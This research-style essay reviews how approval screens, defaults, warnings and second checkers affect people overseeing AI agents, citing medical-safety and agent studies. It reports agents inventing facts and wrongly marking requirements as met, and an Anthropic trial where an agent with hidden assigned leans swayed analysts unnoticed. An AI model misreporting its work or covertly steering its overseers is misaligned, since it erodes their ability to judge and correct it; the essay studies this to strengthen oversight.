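The order of the results is plausible, but the study can't establish it. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgments. Each layout had its own questions, so the checklist may have had errors that were easier to find. People also spent over two minutes longer with the checklist, which could account for some of its lead.

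People's preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. When participants ranked the layouts by how well they supported checking, the full list of steps had the best average rank, even though people had missed a lot with it in the first study. Opinions varied widely, however. Of the three short layouts, participants liked the checklist best, partly because it showed what the agent had failed to find. One participant said the other two gave no sign of such gaps.

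The third study combined the most promising features. Its screen showed requirements and assumptions below the full list of steps, with links to the relevant text and screenshots. A green check mark meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant the result was unknown, and a red X meant the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this screen and four with the standard one, and half the answers were wrong.

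Overall accuracy was 77 percent with the new screen and 73 percent with the old one, a difference of two answers out of 48. The reported averages work out to people accepting 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each screen, so the new one did not reduce the miss rate. The whole gain came from people accepting two more right answers.

When people spotted an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new screen and 271 with the old one, though with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. Confidence differed more between the screens. People who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 4.8 with the new screen and 3.6 with the old one, on a scale from 1 to 7.

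The confidence ratings for right answers make this more worrying. With the old screen, people were much surer when they correctly accepted an answer (5.0) than when they wrongly accepted one (3.6). With the new screen, they were about equally sure in both cases (4.7 and 4.8). A team could have used low confidence as a signal to get a second opinion on the old screen, but that signal would have been useless on the new one.

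### Why a sensible plan reassures people

When participants in the second Microsoft study accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". For the aquarium question, a sensible process is to find the prices, multiply by the number of visits and compare the total with the cost of passes. An agent can follow those steps and still invent the child's price. In a flowchart, a box labeled "find the child's price" looks the same whether the agent found the price or guessed it, which may be why people did worst with that format.

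The presence of evidence also reassured people, even when it was inconclusive. Some saw that each requirement had a screenshot and concluded, without opening them all, that the agent had done its work. In the third study, people often checked the arithmetic, where they could be certain of the result, and missed an error elsewhere.

The researchers suspect that the green check marks added to the false confidence. The screen showed a green mark whenever the agent reported that it had met a requirement, even if the report was wrong. One participant said that a check mark makes the system seem completely certain. Nobody tested the screen without the marks, so their effect is still a guess, but a designer can avoid the risk by reserving the green mark for requirements that independent software has verified and giving the others a plain label such as "reported by the agent".

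The Consent Ledger seems to have had the opposite effect on confidence. People's stated confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log (0.143 versus 0.164, where 0 is a perfect match). This may be because the ledger describes an effect and leaves the judgment to the approver, whereas a check mark shows a requirement as already met. The two studies used different tasks and people, so this explanation needs a direct test.

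A larger experiment shows that people may learn little from how a plan looks. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people an assistant built on OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 model and six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, setting alarms and planning a trip. The researchers judged three of the initial plans faultless and three flawed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

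Among the 127 people who could not edit the plans, an average of 87 percent trusted the good plans, and the same share trusted the flawed ones. By that measure, their sensitivity was 0. All the plans had numbered steps in clear language and covered most of the task, which He and colleagues think made the flawed ones convincing.

But some of the flaws were technical. In a currency exchange task, the user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it would skip a transaction. The tutorial explained this rule, but a newcomer could easily miss the problem when reading the plan. About 84 percent of the people who couldn't edit the plan trusted it, and it failed every time.

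The quality of a plan also didn't reliably predict the result. With no user involvement, the flawed credit card plan led to the right outcome 78 percent of the time. The faultless travel plan did so only 6 percent of the time, because the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Even an approver who judged the travel plan correctly would have needed to see the itinerary before the assistant booked anything.

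### Letting people edit the plan

An approver who finds a problem may want to fix it instead of rejecting the whole plan. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, the coding agent Devin and Microsoft's Agent Framework let people attach comments or changes when they review a plan. Editing also seems likely to make people read the plan more closely.

He and colleagues tested this by letting 121 of their participants add, delete, split and rewrite steps. Editing did not help people tell which plans to trust. It did raise the success rate on the currency exchange from 0 to about 11 percent, as some people split the faulty step in two. But people also changed plans that needed no changes. For the alarm task, which began with a faultless plan, success fell from about 92 to 78 percent. Editing also made the work more mentally demanding.

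In one case, involving people during the work helped more. When they could review and correct each action, success on the travel task rose from about 5 to 23 percent because some of them noticed the wrong itinerary. The itinerary was a concrete choice that they could compare with the request, and the plan had not included it.

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better editing tools would help. Thirteen people used two versions of software that displayed plans as diagrams of linked steps. In the basic version, they could change individual steps or ask the model to revise the whole plan. The advanced version added tools for revising a selected part and for merging or splitting steps. They produced slightly better plans with the basic version, but needed fewer messages to revise a plan with the advanced one.

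Ten of the 13 participants inspected the plan thoroughly before running it. The other three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to edit. Both groups checked less as the sessions went on, and tired participants began to accept results that merely looked plausible. Sessions lasted between 70 and 171 minutes, which is longer than most approvals take but not unusual for an afternoon of supervising agents.

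The same team tested how well models revise plans by giving them 1,150 damaged plans with repair instructions. Models sometimes changed steps that didn't need changing when they rewrote the whole plan. Revising only the selected part left the rest intact, but the result was usually further from the correct structure than a full rewrite. On mathematical tasks, 84 percent of the fully rewritten plans led to the right answer, compared with about 55 percent of the partly revised ones.

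An approver who requests one change may therefore get a plan that has other changes or no longer works. After any edit, the software should mark every difference from the previous version and ask for approval again. Several participants in the first Microsoft study asked for such a comparison when the agent changed its plan.

### What changed detection on drug labels and checklists

Hospitals have tried simpler changes to how information looks. In tall-man lettering, capital letters mark where two similar drug names differ, as in DOPamine and DOBUTamine. *A systematic literature review on strategies to avoid look-alike errors of labels* (Larmené-Beld, Alting and Taxis, 2018) found 11 studies of tall-man lettering, nearly all in laboratories. By the review's count, six of the seven experiments on error rates found fewer mistakes with the capitals.

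The gains were sometimes large. In one experiment, engineering students compared pairs of names and made errors on 24.2 percent of trials with ordinary lowercase, 8.0 percent with tall-man lettering, 5.1 percent with bold type on the differing letters, and 3.3 percent with both. Pharmacy students' error rate fell from 9.8 percent with ordinary lowercase to 2.5 percent with both.

Hospital records don't show the same benefit. AHRQ PSNet's *Tall Man lettering and potential prescription errors* describes a nine-year study of 42 US children's hospitals that found no measurable reduction in 12 kinds of name confusion, chosen in advance, after the lettering came into use. Larmené-Beld and colleagues point out that nobody knew which hospitals had adopted the lettering, when, or for which names, so the study could have missed a real effect.

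The laboratory task also differs from the way many errors happen. Someone comparing two names on a screen only needs to see the difference, but capitals won't help a doctor who remembers the wrong name and then finds that name on the list. Some clinicians dislike the lettering or don't understand it. In *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, a general practitioner wasn't sure what the capitals were supposed to highlight.

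On an agent's approval screen, bolding the part where "db-**prod**-1" differs from "db-**prep**-1" takes almost no effort and may prevent some misreadings. It won't help an approver who has forgotten which server the user meant.

Symbols and colors have also reduced errors in some studies. *An iconic language for the graphical representation of medical concepts* compared drug information written as text with the same information shown as icons. Physicians answered faster with the icons and made 13 errors in 220 answers, compared with 27 with text. Most errors with text came from the longer documents, which averaged 440 words. In *Right-brain utilization in pharmacists' dispensing processes*, pharmacists made dispensing errors in 13.6 percent of cases with a numeral-based display and 5.5 percent with one that used colors and symbols. In a second pair of displays, the rates were 10.0 and 6.4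 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Color may help less outside the laboratory, since one hospital in the review by Larmené-Beld and colleagues found no fewer errors after it introduced color-coded syringe labels.

Research on checklists shows more clearly which wording helps. In a simulation of chemotherapy treatment, ten nurses used an older and a newer checklist to check another nurse's work, some of which contained deliberate errors. The newer checklist had a specific line telling them to compare the name and record number on the patient's armband with the drug label. They caught 80 percent of the patient identity errors with that line and 15 percent without it. The newer checklist also had a prominent reminder to stop and consider whether the order made sense, but the nurses caught none of the clinical judgment errors with either version.

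Pfeiffer (2020) distinguishes two kinds of checking. Comparing prepared drugs with a prescription takes attention but little critical thought, while finding a mistake in the prescription itself requires the checker to reason about the patient. A question such as "Does the recipient match the instruction?" could help an approver with the first kind, but "Is this plan safe?" probably won't help much with the second.

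The nurses also had to make each comparison themselves, whereas the Microsoft checklist came already filled in. This may partly explain why the armband line helped and the check marks did not. It would fit the earlier finding that typing a patient's details prevented more errors than clicking to confirm them. An approval screen could show the user's limit beside the attachment's contents and prompt the approver to judge whether they match, without suggesting an answer.

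Counts of reported errors are less useful for judging a layout. Pharmacists at one health system reported errors in chemotherapy orders at 2.4 times the earlier rate after an electronic checklist was introduced for their reviews, according to a 2023 abstract reprinted by IVTeam. They may have found more errors, or the checklist may have led them to record errors they were already finding.

### Matching the layout to the request

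A fuller screen can be worth using for some requests but not others. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests with 10 bad ones, approvers would accept about 5.5 of the bad requests with the short description and 2.4 with the Consent Ledger, if they performed as the volunteers did. With the ledger, they would also spend about 47 more hours reading, or 15 hours for each additional bad request stopped, and would refuse about 580 more good requests.

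If software could pick out 500 requests that included all 10 bad ones and show the ledger only for those, approvers would spend less than two and a half extra hours reading and would refuse about 30 more requests. Real approvers who rarely see a bad request would probably catch fewer than the volunteers did, which is another reason to save the longer ledger screen for a smaller group of requests.

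Lineage is a practical way to choose that group. An email whose attachment comes partly from restricted files needs a statement of the consequence, with the supporting steps one click away. A command to delete a folder usually doesn't need its history, because the folder's exact path and current state are more informative. For a plan the agent hasn't started, a short list of assumptions is probably the most useful addition, because the user can correct an assumption such as "the auditor may see individual invoices" without reading the steps.

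## Keeping defaults and recommendations from deciding the outcome

An assumption on an approval screen is a default, a value or choice already filled in that takes effect unless the approver changes it. Drug-ordering software fills in usual doses, and an agent's approval request may fill in a folder, a recipient or the answer "approve". Agents also recommend options while they work, long before they request approval.

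Suppose an agent proposes to delete export files more than 30 days old, though the user never specified an age. One user might approve without noticing the 30. Another might notice it, assume the agent had a reason for it, and accept it as advice. A third might find 30 too short and raise it to 45, but would have typed 90 into an empty field. The third user's mistake is anchoring. The 2026 paper *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* describes anchoring as adjusting too little from an initial value, even an irrelevant one.

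Bold type might help the first user notice the number, and a note that the agent picked it without evidence might help the second. Neither is likely to help the third much, since that user has already read the number and rejected it.

### Defaults in drug orders

Pontefract, Coleman and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support*, held focus groups with 16 pharmacists and 11 physicians at two English hospitals. At one of them, pharmacists can attach a message to any prescription they question. A physician there estimated that "easily 30–40%" of these messages concerned doses that differed from the system's standard dose, though nobody counted them. Pharmacists and physicians both described doctors accepting a proposed order they had not intended.

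The order of a list can have the same effect. A pharmacist said that prescribers of one asthma drug often left the inhaler type as Accuhaler because it came first alphabetically. The list's designers may not have thought of the first option as a default.

Defaults also make errors harder for the next person to judge, because a standard dose looks the same whether the doctor chose it or overlooked it. After reading a pharmacist's query, one physician would think "maybe this prescribing error was on purpose", find nothing in the notes, and change the dose, assuming it was a mistake. Approval software could avoid this by recording whether a person entered a value, confirmed it or left it alone, and showing that to later reviewers.

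The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, a state agency that collects hospitals' incident reports, examined 324 reports of default-value errors in a 2013 review. Of these, 200 involved a drug given at the wrong time, 71 a wrong dose, and 28 an automatic stop that ended a treatment inappropriately. In about 97 percent of the reports, the error did no harm. One of the four patients harmed developed a fever after a default stop time cancelled an antibiotic.

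In some of these cases, staff failed to change a default. In others, the software overwrote a value that someone had typed, or filled in a field that someone had left blank. A prominent display before the decision can't prevent the second kind of error, because the person has already entered the right value. The software needs to show the values after it has finished changing them. The 324 cases were reported voluntarily, so they don't show how often defaults cause errors.

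Experiments with opioid prescriptions give a better measure of how far a default moves people. Juan Carlos Montoy and colleagues (2020) varied the default number of tablets on the order screen in two emergency departments, setting it to 5, 10 or 15 in some periods and leaving it blank in others. Across 4,320 prescriptions by 104 clinicians, each extra tablet in the default added an average of 0.19 tablets to the prescription. Raising the default from 5 to 15 would therefore add about two tablets.

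The average doesn't show how the default worked. It would be about the same if a fifth of clinicians kept the default and the rest ignored it, or if every clinician adjusted four fifths of the way from the default to their own preference. Kit Delgado and colleagues (2018) found that after two Philadelphia emergency departments introduced a default of 10 tablets, the share of prescriptions for exactly 10 rose from about 21 to 43 percent. This increase suggests that many clinicians accepted the number, either as advice or without thinking about it. Anchoring alone would tend to leave more prescriptions close to 10 but not exactly 10.

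### How a label changed testing for lung clots

Words can also influence a decision before the person has looked at the facts. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined 108,019 visits to US veterans' emergency departments by people with heart failure who were short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a blood clot in the lung, which needs different treatment. Before the doctor saw the patient, a nurse recorded the reason for the visit, and mentioned heart failure in only 4.1 percent of visits.

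When the note mentioned heart failure, doctors tested 8.8 percent of patients for a clot, compared with 13.4 percent otherwise, after adjustment for differences between patients. Those who were tested got the test about 15 minutes later, and doctors diagnosed fewer clots during the visit. But over the next 30 days, about the same share of both groups had a diagnosed clot (1.2 and 1.1 percent), so the lower rate of testing didn't seem to reflect a lower risk.

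This is a natural experiment only if the nurse's wording was unrelated to the patient's condition, and Ly and colleagues say the wording was probably not random. JournalFeed's *anchoring does triage information bias our workup* reports that about 44 percent of patients whose note mentioned heart failure had been hospitalized for it before, compared with about 26 percent of the others. A doctor might sensibly suspect heart failure again in a patient with that history. Some patients may also have told both the nurse and the doctor that it felt like their heart failure. Some of the tests the study counted also have other uses.

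The similar 30-day rates address only part of this objection. The clot risk in the group with heart failure in the note could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth lower to about a third higher. The evidence of delayed diagnosis is even weaker, because doctors found a clot during only about two of the roughly 4,400 visits that make up the 4.1 percent. The difference in testing is well established, and anchoring plausibly explains some of it.

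An agent's approval request often has a similar label, such as "Routine cleanup", above a command that deletes something. Ly and colleagues suggest giving doctors the general symptoms instead of a specific diagnosis. Similarly, an approval request can show the command and its target first, and put the agent's description below them or leave it out. A reference point can be useful when it rests on evidence. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* notes that accurate base rates can guide clinicians, and an approver might likewise benefit from knowing, for example, that users had to restore one in 20 folders deleted this way.

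### When to fill in an answer

Defaults can do a lot of good. Mitesh Patel and colleagues (2016) studied a health system that began prescribing the generic version of a drug by default, with a box doctors could tick to insist on the brand. The share of prescriptions that were generic rose from 75.3 to 98.4 percent. When Alexander Chiu and colleagues (2018) lowered a default for opioids after surgery from 30 pills to 12, the median prescription fell from 30 to 20, with no significant rise in refills. Many surgeons evidently still changed the number, and most patients seem to have managed with fewer pills.

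A blank field has errors of its own. The UCSF resident typed the number 160 correctly and got the unit wrong. Suppose that a default is right for a share p of cases, that people leave it in place in a share a of the cases where it is wrong, and that they make an error in a share b of cases when they start from a blank. If they make no other errors with the default, it produces fewer errors than a blank when:

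(1 − p) × a < b

If the default is right 95 percent of the time and people leave half of the wrong ones unchanged, 2.5 percent of cases end in error. A blank field is better only if people fill it in incorrectly less than 2.5 percent of the time.

This formula weights all errors equally, so it is a bad guide to setting the default on an approve button. A preselected "approve" would nearly always be right, but the rare wrong approval could do far more harm than a needless refusal. It seems wise to preselect neither option and to make sure that pressing Enter out of habit doesn't approve anything. The approver then needs one deliberate keystroke to choose. There seems to be no published test of how many bad approvals this would prevent, and people can learn to press a different key just as automatically.

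Designers can use defaults more freely when they limit what an agent may do. If the screen preselects "move to trash" instead of "delete permanently", or "only files you created" instead of "all files", an inattentive user gets the safer result. Yang and colleagues found that stating such limits greatly improved automated checks, and a default is an easy way to state them. A user who needs the wider scope can choose it, and the worst result of overlooking the default is an unfinished task.

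Defaults work poorly for facts about a particular case. A pharmacist in one of Pontefract's focus groups said defaults were least useful for recording the drugs a patient already takes. Similarly, an agent shouldn't assume that the latest backup was yesterday's just because backups usually run every night.

### Anthropic's trial with 50 analysts

Agents influence people most directly through recommendations. Anthropic researchers Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested what happens when an agent favors an option for no good reason, and described the study in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) and the accompanying paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* They asked 50 professional analysts to estimate how much an advice service benefited the members of a fictional farming cooperative, and to recommend whether to extend or end the service. The analysts worked in Claude Code for about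 an hour. All had passed a test on causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, but they were new to farming.

The board would keep the program if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 percent, but hadn't defined productivity. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions that each analyst faced, each with two defensible options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
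|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per dollar of operating cost |
| Method | Compare how farms changed after enrolling | Compare farms' levels, adjusting for other differences |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Larger producers count more |
| Recommendation | Extend the program | End it |

Each of the first four choices could move the estimate by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). An analyst could therefore reach an estimate above or below the board's threshold without making a mistake.

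For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts knew about the coin flips or suspected that the agent's views had been assigned.

On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favored it than when the agent favored the alternative. If no analyst chose an option just to oppose the agent, the agent's preference determined about 72 percent of the decisions. In the other 28 percent, the analysts would have chosen the same option whichever one the agent favored, and they agreed with the agent half the time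 by chance.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60 percent of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in about 7 percent when it agreed. These percentages come from few decisions, because the agent gave its view first on 77 percent of the 200. The analyst may have spoken first on the remaining 46 or so, and the coin flip would have produced disagreement on about half of those.

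The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the leans on the four earlier decisions predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to extend or end the program, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and it covers at most 50 recommendations, so the 82 percent is less certain than the 86. Still, it makes sense that someone who had accepted the agent's measure, method, farms and weights would usually reach the conclusion those choices led to.

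When the analysts later justified their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. Fifty-two percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. A person asked to justify a method will naturally explain its merits without adding who first suggested it, so leaving out the agent doesn't mean the analysts were hiding its role.

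People can also be sincerely wrong about what influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which manipulated listing prices swayed real estate agents as much as they swayed undergraduates, but the students admitted it and the agents largely denied it. In Anthropic's trial, analysts who followed every lean were as confident in their recommendation as the others, so confidence would not have revealed who had relied on the AI agent.

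In the trial described in IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), experience, education and trust in AI didn't reliably change how much the analysts followed the agent, although a study of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference. The trial is also limited because the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, and used a single task with made-up data. They also told the agent to take a side, which an ordinary agent might do less insistently.

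The agent also seems to have improved the work. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 6 percent of the analyses done with it and 55 percent of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. But the comparison group was only 11 people, so the 55 percent represents six analyses. They had also chosen to work without AI, and people who make that choice may differ from those who don't. If the difference in quality is real, telling analysts to ignore the agent would reduce its influence but also bring back many mistakes.

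### What the trial says about a harmful plan

The analysts' 86 percent isn't comparable to the 86.4 percent of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved. Each of those approvals was an error, but the analysts had no wrong option to choose, so their figure doesn't measure how well they could spot a bad plan.

Going along with the agent may have been reasonable. An analyst who sees little difference between two methods loses nothing by taking the one the agent prefers, and saves time for harder questions. The same analyst might have objected at once if the agent had proposed deleting the data. The agent was also instructed to give way when the evidence was clearly against it, so the trial can't show how people respond to an agent that keeps defending a bad plan. An agent that deliberately argues for a harmful option is a separate problem.

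The trial is more informative about plans that become harmful through a series of defensible choices. When the coding agent clears "unused files" out of a project, it has to decide whether "unused" means that nothing in the project's code refers to the file or that no program has read it for a month. A programmer might accept either definition. Under the first, the agent will delete the exports folder, which counts as in use under the second because a reporting program reads it every night.

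If the agent suggests the first definition early in the task, the programmer will probably accept it, and the later request to delete "the unused exports folder" will look correct. KIberblick makes a similar point about code review, where a reviewer looking only for mistakes won't notice a choice that wasn't a mistake. The approval request should list the earlier choices the action depends on, mark those the agent suggested, and show what would change under the alternative. In this case, one line would be enough: "'Unused' means not mentioned in the code. If we went by date of last use, this folder would stay."

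The trial also gives reason to treat an approval as weaker evidence of independent judgment. Organizations tend to take a signature as proof of such judgment, an assumption the researchers consider less safe when the signer has worked with an agent, KIberblick reports. According to the same report, they advise teams to decide which choices need a person's own judgment and to set aside time for them.

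### Asking for the approver's judgment first

One remedy is to have people state their own view before they see the agent's. This won't be enough by itself, since most analysts in the trial who had taken a side gave it up when the agent disagreed, but it may still help. If the analysts had taken a side first on the remaining 23 percent of decisions, the reported figures imply that they ended up with the agent's option about 77 percent of the time on those decisions and about 89 percent on the others. However, this difference may exist because the analysts who took a side first knew more about the question.

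*Who Goes First?* (Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of answering before seeing AI advice, using 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording the answer didn't lengthen the task. This looks more like greater willingness to reject advice than better judgment, though it may still be useful for high-stakes actions.

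*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several ways to make people think before accepting AI suggestions about meals, including asking for their own answer first. The 199 participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were just shown an explanation, but they still accepted some. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced these errors most. A company that chooses its approval screen by user satisfaction could easily reject the most effective one.

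Before showing an agent's plan, the software can ask the approver about the expected result, for example "Which folders should this delete?" It asks about the result because the approver can't judge whether a plan is safe before seeing it. The software can then compare the answer with the plan and highlight any folder the approver didn't name. The agent may still talk the approver into the extra deletion, but the approver will have noticed it first, and there will be a record that they changed their mind. Such questions take effort to answer, so they are best kept for irreversible actions.

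### Showing the alternatives

In the trial, the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and the paper attributes the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option". The analysts didn't often ask for that explanation, and on 39 percent of decisions they neither took a position nor requested alternatives. The researchers suggest that agents give the strongest argument for each option or ask for the user's view first. Turner thinks a carefully written file of standing instructions could get a coding agent to point out its choices and explain why an analyst might decide differently.

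They didn't test either suggestion, but an older experiment offers some support. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer (2000) asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing a high or a low price. When the experimenter also asked why that price might be wrong, the gap between the two groups' valuations shrank by roughly two thirds. The experts came up with the reasons themselves, and reading a list an agent wrote may reduce the gap less.

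Extra options also have drawbacks. Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir (1995) found that family doctors were less likely to prescribe a new drug when they had two suitable drugs to choose from than when they had one. The harder choice seems to have led some of them to prescribe neither. An approver shown three versions of a plan might refuse them all, or take the first, as prescribers did with the inhaler.

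The agent usually writes the alternatives, so it can also influence the choice by describing two weak ones beside the one it recommends. An approval screen should use facts that the software has looked up to describe each option under the same headings, such as what it deletes and whether it is reversible. It should always include the option of not acting. Two options are probably enough for most requests, and the screen doesn't need to show alternatives that would lead to the same result.

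### Adding a second checker

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before one of them gives it. Amber Douglass and colleagues (2018) tested this with 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses who treated a simulated patient. The researchers randomly assigned each pair to use a single check or a double check, and planted two errors: a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight and a vial of the wrong drug.

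| Planted error | Caught with a single check | Caught with a double check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose for the patient's weight | 9% | 33% |
| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% |

The double check helped with both errors, but two thirds of the pairs who used it still missed the wrong dose. As with the chemotherapy checklists, it worked better for a simple comparison than for an error that required thinking about the patient. The dose result is also uncertain, since 7 of 21 pairs caught the error with the double check and 2 of 22 without it, and the plausible range for the effect just includes no effect.

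Independent checks were rare, however, on the ordinary wards that Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) studied. They watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital and recorded how each double check took place. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer without hearing the first nurse's. In a primed check, the first nurse says something that could influence the second, such as "This is 5 milligrams, right?" Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of these (1 percent) and a primed check for 3,296 (92.5 percent).

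Where policy required a double check, doses that received one had about as many errors as doses that didn't. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower, with a plausible range from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. Nearly all the checks were primed, and the 36 independent ones were too few to show whether independence would have helped. Where the check was optional, the odds of an error were 29 percent lower when nurses chose to do it. Nurses may check more carefully when they have decided that a dose needs it, or those who volunteer for extra checks may be more careful anyway.

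Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Checks of agent actions would be quicker, but they can still take more time than they are worth. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, approvers let about 8.6 of the 10 bad ones through. If a second person with the same error rates independently reviewed everything the first approved, they would stop about 1.2 more bad requests and refuse about 900 more good ones. At 20 seconds a request, the second review would take 50 hours. If the second person saw the first approval and simply agreed with it, as the staff at UCSF in effect did, the second review would stop no more bad requests.

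A second checker is therefore worth adding mainly for a small number of irreversible actions. To keep the check independent, the software should give the second checker the user's instruction, the exact action and the current state, but not the first checker's decision or the agent's arguments. It should show the two decisions together only after both checkers have answered.

A second AI model would be cheaper, but it may not be independent of the first. When Anthropic's researchers ran the farming analysis with an agent that had no assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. Another copy of that agent would probably approve those choices because it would have made them itself. According to IT之家, the researchers warned that many teams using one model could mistake its preferences for a consensus. A model from a different developer might disagree more often. To check,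 a team can give both models the same decisions separately and count how often their choices differ.

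## Writing warnings and hard stops

When the second checker is software, its objections usually reach the approver as warnings. A designer has to choose what triggers a warning, whether it interrupts the approver, how the approver can dismiss it, how to word it, and who receives it. The table compares the overdose warning at UCSF with one that an agent's approval screen might show:

| Choice | Overdose warning at UCSF | Warning about deleting a folder |
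|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A dose far above the usual range | Another program read the folder last night |
| Interruption | Staff had to click it away | It appears when the approver opens the request |
| Dismissal | A click | A click, a typed reason, or a colleague's agreement |
| Wording | Much like many trivial warnings | The name of the program and the time |
| Recipient | The resident, then the pharmacist | The user, the owner of the other program, or both |

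At UCSF, only the trigger worked well.

### What an override means

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of warnings about drugs that can be harmful together. Clinicians overrode, or went ahead despite, an average of 79.8 percent of these warnings, with rates from 55.4 to 95.7 percent in individual studies. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2 percent to more than 90 percent, so a high override rate alone is weak evidence of danger.

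Some people override a warning but still follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2 percent of 7,098 drug interaction warnings in 2020. Their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33 percent) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1 percent). If they did what they said, they rejected the advice in only about 37 percent of the warnings, but a busy doctor may pick a reason just to close the window. A user who learns from a warning that a folder has no backup, makes one and then approves the deletion has also followed the warning while overriding it. The log should record what the user did between the warning and the approval.

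Clinicians also respond differently to the same warning for different patients. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians accepted 63 percent of the warnings overall, but only 40 percent when the patient had taken such a painkiller before. The rate for the other patients, calculated from the paper's figures, was 96 percent. A clinician might reasonably think that a patient who has taken the drug before tolerates it, although past use doesn't rule out later harm.

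People often cite high override rates as proof of alert fatigue, in which clinicians pay less attention to warnings because most of them don't matter. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue, which was the number of alerts. Only three reported inappropriate overrides. The paper proposes measuring alert fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

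Clinicians accepted between 60 and 66 percent of the painkiller warnings each year from 2020 to 2024, with no obvious decline of this kind, while the number of warnings rose from 232 to 612 a year. The decline over a session in Anthropic's tester study looks more like fatigue, although careless testers may explain part of it.

Asking people whether warnings tire them can mislead too. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician said the hospital's alerts caused no fatigue because staff had stopped relying on them.

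The evidence that warnings change prescriptions is stronger than the evidence that they protect patients. Almost all of the 69 studies in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found better prescribing, and most of those that measured patient outcomes found a benefit. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) covered only interaction warnings and found eight controlled studies, with 43,413 patients. The warnings modestly changed prescribing, but the odds of the harm they targeted were only 14 percent lower, with a plausible range from 44 percent lower to 34 percent higher. Interaction warnings may be less useful than other kinds, such as those about doses for patients with weak kidneys.

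### Why most warnings are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false warnings when bad actions are rare. If b is the base rate, c is the share of bad actions the software flags and f is the share of good actions it flags, then:

share of warnings that are true = (b × c) / [b × c + (1 − b) × f]

Suppose the software flags 90 percent of bad actions and 5 percent of good ones. For 10,000 requests, the result depends heavily on the base rate:

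| Base rate | True warnings | False warnings | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 900 | 450 | 67% |

At the lowest base rate, an approver who dismissed every warning would be right 98 percent of the time but would let through all nine flagged bad actions.

Catching more bad actions barely raises the share of warnings that are true. If the software flagged all ten bad actions, only 2 percent of its warnings would be true. If it instead flagged only 0.5 percent of good actions, 15 percent would be true. For half of its warnings to be true, it could flag only about one good action in 1,100.

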